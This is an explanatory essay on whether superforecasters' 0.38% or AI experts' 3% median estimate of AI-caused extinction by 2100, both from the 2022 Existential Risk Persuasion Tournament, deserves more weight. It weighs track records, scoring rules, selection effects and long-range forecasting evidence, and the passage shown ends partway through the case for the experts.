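# Superforecasters or AI-risk experts: whose estimate of extinction risk should carry more weight?

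## The two groups, the 2022 tournament and the problem of whom to believe

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). FRI asked two kinds of forecaster how likely it is that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median (middle) answer of 0.38%, while AI experts gave a median of 3%. FRI also asked about nuclear weapons and biological risks.

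Both numbers are small, and so is the gap between them in percentage points, but the gap still matters. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, explained why in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A planner who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the harm it would cause gets a result roughly eight times larger with the experts' figure than with the superforecasters'. Going from 50% to 60% is a bigger change in percentage points but raises the result by only a fifth. When Matt Clancy studied whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers, many of his results depended on which group's XPT forecasts he used.

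Someone setting a whole budget for these risks probably needs to know which group is right, but someone placing a small extra grant may not. Rose Hadshar, in a summary of the AI results written with FRI, reports that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. But when FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on any of the risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear risk first.

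### Who took part

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, identified the superforecasters through large forecasting tournaments funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Participants gave probabilities for outcomes such as the winner of a foreign election, the price of gold or protests in a given country, mostly up to about two years ahead. According to Calibration Ledger, a website that collects published accuracy results, the title went to the top 2% of forecasters by accuracy in the first year. FRI recruited from this pool by writing to people personally and posting on the superforecasters' shared forum.

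No such test existed for the experts. FRI approached academic labs, companies and think tanks working on AI, biological risk, nuclear risk and climate change, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled their disagreements. FRI wanted experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject, so it took more AI experts than climate experts.

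Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the result was a convenience sample of whoever was willing to spend four months on the exercise. He contrasted it with Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers, which start from a defined list of computer science authors, so readers at least know which population the answers come from. The XPT's "AI experts" are participants whom FRI classed as having expertise in AI or its risks, so the 3% does not represent the views of AI researchers in general. The experts also moved in unusually similar social circles. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from FRI's full report quoted in a reader's comment on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The effective altruism movement counts extinction risk among its main concerns.

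Self-selection could have raised or lowered either group's median. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most worried experts may have preferred to work on the dangers rather than spend perhaps fifty hours forecasting them.

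Hadshar's text gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, 169 people in all, but the two figures are probably swapped, because the table in the same post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The number of AI experts who answered those questions matters more here. Only 30 answered the one on AI catastrophe and 29 the one on AI extinction, so the 3% figure is the median of 29 answers.

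### How the tournament worked

FRI spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from minor harms to human extinction. In the XPT, extinction means fewer than 5,000 humans remain, and catastrophe means at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. Participants had to answer the core questions about these outcomes for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

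The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts in private. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and discussed the questions and revised their answers. In the third stage, FRI merged the two kinds of team so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other directly. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants did all of this in writing on an online platform and wrote more than five million words of explanation, but the debate changed few minds.

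Teammates voted on whose comments and written rationales had helped most, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners. This is the "persuasion" in the tournament's name. For the shorter-run questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, which it would pay by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting their true beliefs. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

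A formula of that kind needs a known outcome, and the questions about 2100 will not have one for decades. Few people will work harder today for a small payment at the end of the century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes a field with slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for the outcomes that matter. So for the long-run questions, FRI paid people for how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, which it could check at once.

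The method is reciprocal scoring, and Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning behind it in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Imagine that three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. Now suppose that Anna always does the serious work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, and that all three expect serious work to lead everyone to the same number. Then only the third equilibrium remains, and the easiest way for Bob to predict the others' answers is to try to find the right answer himself.

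The method relies heavily on the last of those assumptions. It is a strong assumption for AI risk, where two groups that had both worked on the question for months finished almost eightfold apart. Karger and colleagues also list ways the method can go wrong. A forecaster who thinks her colleagues are biased will shift her answer towards their bias, and one who holds private information has reason to leave it out. They propose large teams to address the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%.

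Some experimental evidence supports rewarding people for predicting what superforecasters would say. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,500 members of the public to three groups and asked them questions that would soon have answers. One group had no incentive to be accurate, one earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and one earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the group with no incentive. It is unknown whether the same holds for forecasts over eighty years.

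In the XPT, each participant gave three answers to every long-run question: their own belief, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. FRI scored only the two predictions, and it calls skill at making them "intersubjective accuracy". Hadshar counts it in the tournament's favour that it rewarded accuracy on long-run questions, which ordinary surveys do not. That is true of the exercise as a whole, but no payment depended on the published medians of 0.38% and 3%, because they are the participants' own beliefs.

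### The medians, and the figures people confuse with them

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (experts in all fields) |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% (experts in all fields) |

The lower two rows come from FRI's announcement. Unlike the upper two, they cover all dangers combined, and their expert column includes specialists in nuclear weapons, disease and climate. The 6% and 1% figures are nevertheless often cited as estimates of AI risk. Later in the Rodriguez and Harris interview, after giving the AI extinction figures correctly, Karger himself misremembered them as 6% and 1%. The mistake is easy to make because 6% also happened to be the AI experts' median for AI extinction in the first, private stage,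 before it fell to 3%.

The two groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI differ by a smaller factor at later dates. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, a ratio of 200. For 2050 the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a ratio of about 37, and for 2100 the ratio was about 8. At least part of the disagreement seems to be about how soon the danger could arrive.

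### Why reaching 2100 would not settle it

Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which estimate was right. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the true chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 3% and that it is 0.38%. The probability of survival is 97% under the first hypothesis and 99.62% under the second. If humanity survives, the observer applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, and multiplies the odds in favor of the lower figure by 99.62/97, or about 1.027. Confidence in that figure rises from 50% to 50.7%. To reach odds of twenty to one, the observer would need to see about 110 independent worlds all survive the same century.

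Extinction would be far stronger evidence, favouring the higher figure by about eight to one, but almost nobody would be left to use it. An AI catastrophe would favour the experts' 12% over the superforecasters' 2.13% by between five and six to one, and most of humanity might survive it. A century without a catastrophe would raise the observer's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 53%. Either result would come too late to help anyone who has to act now. Researchers have therefore looked for proxy questions, which resolve soon and might indicate who is right about the long-run question. When the answer to a proxy question would change someone's long-run estimate, they call the question a crux.

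The same arithmetic limits how well anyone can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events and about ten occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. Checking this takes many events, and at 0.38% it takes thousands. Karger pointed out that there is hardly any research on accuracy at very low probabilities, because rare events mostly don't happen, whatever probability a forecaster gave them.

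He also had a reason to worry about the numbers themselves. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the probability of AI extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between the medians of the two XPT groups. FRI then showed them a list of unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again, and the median dropped to one in 30 million. Some respondents seem to have just picked the lowest figure on the list, since they picked the new lowest figure when FRI removed the smallest examples. As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not run this test on superforecasters or experts. People with long practice in estimating probabilities may well change their answers less, but nobody knows how much less.

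### Two ways of judging, and what it means to defer

Forecasters distinguish between the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases, and the inside view, which judges it by how the case itself works. Someone taking the outside view of AI might ask how often new technologies have killed a large part of humanity, or how often predictions of doom have come true. Someone taking the inside view would ask what future systems will be able to do, whether their makers can control them, and what could happen if they can't. Most people mix the two, and their estimates depend heavily on which cases they count as similar.

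The XPT groups agreed where a usable record exists. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%, so the experts evidently don't give high numbers to everything. The two groups disagreed on questions where there is no long run of past cases to count.

An outsider who can't resolve such a disagreement by studying it may decide to defer, which means adopting someone's estimate, or moving towards it, because of who holds it rather than because of the argument for it. An outsider can defer partially, or defer to several people at once by pooling, which combines their probabilities into one by a stated rule. Some deference also happened inside the tournament. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on the figures in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher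 Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. That goes too far, since a well-informed person's opinion is some evidence, but the outsider still has the difficulty of judging how much, which depends on what one knows about the person.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should decide which of two or more rival experts is most credible. He identified five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the arguments each side offers, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* turns nearly the same list into questions for policy makers, on the grounds that people who cannot judge a claim themselves may still be able to judge which expert to believe.

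The arguments are the most natural place to begin, but they are often the hardest to use because the novice may not be able to follow them. Goldman suggests watching how the exchange goes. If one side keeps answering objections and the other keeps leaving them unanswered, that is a sign that the first side understands the subject better, although a quick debater can give the same impression without being right.

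The value of agreement by others depends on how independently they reached their views, so counting them isn't enough. A hundred disciples who repeat whatever their teacher believes add nothing to the teacher's word. Both XPT groups fall somewhat short on independence. Many of the experts moved in effective altruist circles, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

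Third-party appraisal covers degrees, jobs, prizes and the judgment of people who assess experts for a living. The title of superforecaster is an unusually strict credential of this kind, because its holders earned it by measured accuracy. FRI made another such appraisal when it sorted applicants by publications and work history, but this assessed their familiarity with a field rather than their success in predicting it.

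Interests and biases include money, career and, less visibly, prior conviction. People who already fear AI are more likely to work on AI risk, so the experts' alarm may be partly a reason they entered the field rather than a result of what they learned there. A superforecaster whose reputation rests on sober estimates could have different reasons to resist a dramatic one.

Track record is the evidence a novice can check with the least technical knowledge. In Goldman's example, a layperson who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still go outside on the predicted day and look. The superforecasters have a record of this kind, which the AI experts, as a group, lacked in 2022. But it covers elections and prices over a year or two, and Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence that it carries over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. The XPT also included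 short-run questions that could extend this record, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on those that have resolved and beliefs about existential risk.

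## The case for giving superforecasters more weight

The usual first argument for the superforecasters is their track record, which the AI experts could not match. Defenders add that superforecasters have little to gain, in money or standing, if AI turns out to be dangerous. Superforecasters also tend to start with how often similar things have happened, and only then consider arguments that this case is different. On this view, careful people settled on 0.38% after months of hearing the other side's arguments, and an outsider needs a good reason to prefer an estimate eight times as high.

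### From political experts to superforecasters

The research behind this view began as a study of experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between countries. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), the specialists were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Those who most disliked leaving a question open were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts within their own field and to resist admitting mistakes. People who doubt the AI-risk experts may be inclined to think these findings apply to those experts too.

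The book is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, though. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the specialists had little reason to do their best, because they had no contest to win and Tetlock had promised them anonymity. The book also did not compare specialists with skilled amateurs, although many people remember it that way. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, 2022), a search for studies that do make that comparison, was done for the consultancy Arb, and Leech later went back to Tetlock's book to check. In the book's main exercise, people with doctorates forecast events in their own area, and others with doctorates, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes", forecast the same events from outside their own. Undergraduates did far worse than the specialists. So the book gives some reason to doubt that narrow specialisation helps much with prediction,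 but no reason to think that knowledge is useless.

Superforecasters came out of a later and better-designed exercise. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102, and volunteers could revise their answers until a question closed. Over all four years, the project gathered more than a million forecasts on over 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical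 Risk Assessments*).

The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive about 45 minutes of training or none, so it could measure the effects of teamwork and training separately. After the first year it put the 60 best performers, the first superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so their scale runs from 0 to 2, and a person who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

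| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| In teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

All forecasters become more accurate as the deadline approaches and news comes in. In the first week, untrained volunteers working alone did barely better than chance, while superforecasters were already more accurate than those volunteers would be in the last week.

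With over two thousand people in the contest, some were bound to do very well by luck. Lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but the superforecasters did not. Few other people who claim good judgment about world affairs have passed a test this strict. According to figures collected by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next across all the volunteers was 0.65. People who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on the others too. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

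### How much of the advantage belongs to the people

The project's best-known results are for its combined forecasts. Its best method beat the simple average of the control group's forecasts by 60% and the rival teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues credit about 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They credit another 35% to the statistical rule for combining the forecasts.

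That rule turns each probability into odds, takes the geometric mean and raises the result to a power. If $n$ forecasters give odds $o_1, \dots, o_n$, the combined odds are

$$(o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_n)^{a/n}$$

where the project estimated $a$ from past data. Suppose three people all say 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3, and $a$ is 2. The combined odds are 49 to 9, or about 84%. Going beyond what anyone said can make sense because each person may know something that the others don't, so that the group as a whole has more evidence than any member. The project also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records.

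The choice of rule matters a great deal for the most famous claim about superforecasters, that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. The figure appeared in a *Washington Post* column in 2013. People usually cite a study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues to support it. That study compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate, but it drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wrote *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* for Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work. They acknowledge that they have no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

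Leech and Yagudin found that roughly the same pool of volunteers compared very differently with the analysts depending on how the volunteers' answers were combined. A plain average was notably worse than the analysts' market, the project's own prediction market was about as good, and the best method was a third better. Yagudin suspects that applying the best method to the analysts' forecasts too would have closed part of the gap. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, added that the analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

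The defenders can partly answer this. In the fourth year the project ran a prediction market for superforecasters only, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the market and the weighted rule. AI Impacts also notes that the rule helped ordinary forecasters most and superforecasters little. This helps the case for the XPT figure, because 0.38% is a plain median without any such adjustment. The argument is still indirect, since it combines comparisons from two different years, on different questions.

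Direct comparisons with subject experts are rare. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they could not say the same about experts. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In others, the experts were too few to form a good crowd or had aims besides accuracy. Only one comparison, an unpublished extension of a published study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did better by about 3%. The review took only about two person-weeks. Warren Hatch, replying for Good Judgment, objected that most of the studies did not include superforecasters, and argued for using forecasters and experts together. His objection is fair, but it means there is even less evidence that superforecasters beat experts.

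It is also unclear how much selecting top performers improves forecasts in general. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis of forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus, cites Mannes's 2014 work on 90 data sets, in which selected crowds did only slightly better than whole crowds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's short-run questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

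Subject knowledge probably also contributed to the original success. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the better forecasters in the Good Judgment Project knew more about politics, and everyone who entered had at least a bachelor's degree. They were well-informed generalists answering questions about public affairs. Leech and Yagudin thought that expertise might help much more in a field as complex as machine learning, and suggested looking for competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting, though they were only 40% confident in this. An outsider can reasonably trust a superforecaster over an educated stranger on almost any question, but only a few small studies support trusting superforecasters over specialists in the specialists' own field.

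### Eighty years ahead and below 1%

Even a perfect record on the tournament's questions would fall well short of showing that someone can forecast extinction risk by 2100. When the XPT took place, 2100 was about 78 years away, roughly 280 times the average life of a Good Judgment question. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of the experts in his 2005 book fell towards chance about five years out, and that nobody has shown an ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The few studies of longer-range forecasts don't supply the missing evidence for a question about extinction.

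The small size of the probability is a separate problem. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts sensible answers to the tournament's questions between 10% and 90%. Superforecasters often gave probabilities below 10% as a deadline approached and nothing had happened, but recognizing that time has nearly run out is a different skill from distinguishing a 3% risk from a 0.4% risk decades in advance.

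The Brier score can hardly detect the second skill. Suppose the true chance of an event is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$. Using the single squared difference between forecast and outcome, the forecaster's expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, so the penalty for being wrong is the second term, $(q-p)^2$. A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 70% incurs a penalty of 0.01. A forecaster who says 0.38% when the true probability is 3% incurs about 0.0007, roughly a fifteenth as much, although the estimate is too low by a factor of eight. The project chose its superforecasters by their average Brier scores, so someone could have underestimated small probabilities this badly all year and still qualified.

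A logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident errors more severely, instead gives the 0.38% mistake a larger penalty than the 60% mistake. Mellers and colleagues checked that their main results held under such a rule, but 199 questions, few of them about very unlikely events, could not have revealed much about the accuracy of forecasts below 1%.

Other measures of the superforecasters' precision have the same limit. AI Impacts reports that the average gap between their stated probabilities and how often the events happened was about 0.01, or one percentage point. That is excellent calibration for an election, but the gap is larger than their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, so they could evidently make finer distinctions than that. But this doesn't show that they can distinguish 0.38% from the experts' 3%, since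 both would round to zero.

Researchers in the field say much the same. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that superforecasters may not know enough about the topic. Before the XPT began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommended that participants first practise judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

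The defenders' best reply is that the experts have no record of forecasting events this distant or this improbable either. If nobody has such a record, a forecaster who has proved accurate on hundreds of other questions might still be the better guide. Superforecasters have shown skill across regions and question types, which gives some reason to expect it to carry over to extinction risk. But this argument supports a much weaker claim than people tend to take the word "superforecaster" to imply. It justifies leaning towards the superforecasters' number without showing that the number is right to within a factor of eight.

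### Having nothing riding on the answer

A second argument for the superforecasters is that they weren't selected for their views on AI, which would matter even if their accuracy were ordinary. Suppose a thousand people read an argument that AI could kill everyone. Most doubt it, but the thirty who find it most convincing take jobs in AI safety. Anyone who later polls those thirty will find them alarmed, and probably would have even if the argument had been bad, because most arguments persuade somebody. By Bayes' rule, their alarm should hardly change anyone's confidence in the claim, since it is nearly as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. This holds even if all thirty were careful and honest. The project, by contrast, picked superforecasters for their accuracy on world events before anyone asked them about AI.

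Researchers also face pressures that can discourage low estimates of risk. A researcher who decides after ten years that her subject is not very dangerous may lose funding, friends and some of her reasons for choosing it. Colleagues who expect a disaster may also see a low estimate as complacent. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% has less to lose, because she can go on forecasting other subjects, such as elections.

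About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which suggests that the experts had closer ties to that movement. But the 42% covers experts in all fields, not just AI, and attending a meetup is only weak evidence of what someone believes.

The forecasts for nuclear war also give a reason to doubt that effective altruist opinion explains the experts' high numbers. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results compared these forecasts. The nuclear experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.55%, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the ratio for AI was very similar, at about 8. Yet Toby Ord, whose book is among the movement's best-known works on the subject, put the nuclear risk at about 0.1% for the century. If the nuclear experts had been repeating the movement's views, their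 figure should have been lower.

The similar ratios are consistent with the broader selection argument that specialists of every kind overrate the danger they chose to study, but they are equally consistent with superforecasters underrating extinction risk in general. FRI also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risk. This suggests that the disagreement reflects a difference in general outlook at least as much as anything either group knew about AI.

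The selection argument would discredit too many people if applied at full strength. People who find epidemics frightening are more likely to become epidemiologists, and nobody concludes that a government should ask someone else about epidemics. Outsiders should worry more about selection among AI-risk experts, because epidemiologists can correct their estimates as outbreaks come and go, while people who study AI extinction get no such feedback. But even then, selection only weakens the experts' alarm as evidence without strengthening the superforecasters' calm, since superforecasters may be unconvinced either because the argument is bad or because they haven't thought about it for long.

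Superforecasters have attachments too, and one who announces a 20% chance of extinction may worry about looking like the pundits the project set out to improve on. They also have similar outlooks. Mellers and colleagues describe them as more inclined than others to a secular worldview in which everything follows the laws of science. One XPT participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, suspected that experts overrated the risks and superforecasters underrated them, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Skilled forecasters also disagree about AI risk. The forecasting team Samotsvety, for example, gives higher figures than the XPT's superforecasters.

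Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He guessed that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, and so more likely to accept arguments for extinction. Nobody has tested the participants' personalities, but if he is right, this selection raised the experts' 3% estimate relative to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

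### Starting from what usually happens

The superforecasters' third advantage is their method. The Good Judgment Project trained volunteers to look at several reference classes, or sets of similar past cases, before considering what was special about the case in hand. To estimate whether a president will fall within six months, a forecaster first finds out how often presidents in comparable trouble have fallen in that time, then adjusts for this president's army, economy and rivals. The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of, so a forecaster who starts with the details of the case will usually end up close to the estimate those details suggested.

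Vivid scenarios mislead because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose a path to disaster has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the previous steps have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 to the power of 5, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the ending is too. A base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, protects against this mistake because it doesn't depend on how well anyone tells the story.

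Some evidence suggests that using comparison classes helps. The project asked trained volunteers to record which parts of the training they had used for each forecast. According to AI Impacts, forecasts labelled "comparison classes" had an average Brier score of 0.17, while the next-best label averaged 0.26. The gap is large, but the volunteers chose the labels themselves. They probably used comparison classes most on questions with many comparable cases, which were probably easier.

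For AI extinction, though, the choice of comparison cases can largely determine the estimate. Considering several scenarios can also raise the estimate. If there are five independent routes to a disaster and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads there is about 23%. Someone who breaks a single scenario into steps, finds it improbable and stops there will underestimate the danger.

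Volunteers also practised the habit on short questions. Over 102 days most governments survive and most borders don't move, so a forecaster who leans towards no change will do well. One of the project's training modules warned volunteers against predicting too much change. That advice is good for a three-month question but much less clearly good for one about the rest of the century. Tetlock and colleagues report that even on short questions, forecasters lost more accuracy by underreacting to news than by overreacting.

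### Do the best judges of other people's forecasts give lower risks?

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that XPT participants with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning they were better at predicting other forecasters' estimates, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is further support for the superforecasters' lower estimates if people who predict other forecasters well also predict events well.

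There is some support for that "if". In the discussion under Leech and Yagudin's review, Yagudin quoted a 2022 paper on how to identify accurate forecasters early. The most impressive results came from measures that compare a person's estimates with the consensus, which did better than asking people about their expertise or way of thinking. But those questions had answers, and on such questions the consensus of a decent crowd is usually close to the truth, so a person who can predict the consensus is also close to the right answer. If the whole crowd shares a mistake, these measures give the highest score to the person who best predicts the mistaken consensus.

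The XPT result could also have arisen without any difference in judgment, because people often assume that others think much as they do. The median estimates of the chance of AI extinction were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. A participant who believed the chance was 20%, and predicted that number for both groups, would miss the medians by about 20 and 17 percentage points. One who believed it was 0.1% and did the same would miss by only about 0.3 and 3. The second would look like a far better judge of other people, although both used the same method and neither learned anything about AI. Something like this seems to have happened, since the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated how much long-run risk others saw in it.

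*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper by the inventors of the method, calls such scores "imperfect proxies" and says they deserve credit only where they prove useful, for instance by predicting outcomes that people can check. The Forecasting Research Institute reported no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the low estimates have no such support so far. Until some appears, the result mostly shows that people with low estimates had a better idea of what the other participants thought.

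## The case for giving AI-risk experts more weight

People who side with the AI experts usually doubt how much the superforecasters' record shows, because it comes from fairly ordinary years and from questions on which a careful newspaper reader could learn much of what mattered. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explained the argument that if AI is changing so fast that only people working at its frontier understand it, an outsider may do better to defer to them than to someone who forecast elections accurately.

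Some of what AI-risk experts know is technical. Suppose a company announces that its new model has passed a hard mathematics exam. A generalist has to find out whether the model can do something new or whether the exam questions were in its training data. A researcher in the field may already know, or know whom to ask. After hundreds of such announcements, the researcher should have a better idea than the generalist of how fast the technology is advancing, and should notice sooner when the pace changes.

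Someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years has heard most of the objections, so her estimate should already take them into account. A Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, thought this familiarity would also make experts less sensitive than the public to how a question is framed. The public's median estimate of AI extinction risk had fallen by a factor of 600,000 when FRI showed people examples of rare events. The employee expected superforecasters to be less sensitive too, because they are used to probabilities. Another reader replied that the public's change was so large that both groups could be less sensitive and still be heavily influenced by framing.

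The tournament gives some reason to doubt that the experts had already fully considered every relevant argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. Yet the AI experts' median for extinction fell from 6% to 3% in that time, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. If the discussion caused the experts' drop, they must have met arguments they had not fully considered before. Karger thought that news about growing attention to AI safety might also explain it. About half of the experts across all fields left during the tournament, so the AI experts' first and last medians may also describe rather different people.

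These are reasons to expect experts to forecast better, but nobody can check whether their extinction forecasts are better. The most useful evidence comes from other subjects, where specialists made long-range forecasts whose deadlines have since passed.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The best evidence of this kind comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, as a small side exercise in the research behind his *Expert Political Judgment*. The last deadlines passed in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the forecasts.

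Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group judged how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession or a shift in the border between two states. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance.

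He counted people as proliferation experts if they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997 he also required them to have written articles or other analysis on the subject. Four people qualified in 1988 and eleven in 1997, when nine also qualified as experts on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists.

India and Pakistan declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases. The table gives average Brier scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

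| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear proliferation: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear proliferation: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

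Averaged over the three periods, the proliferation experts' scores were about 40% lower than the generalists'. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare and 9% to those that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. The experts had no advantage on borders, and they gave slightly lower probabilities than the generalists to the border changes that happened.

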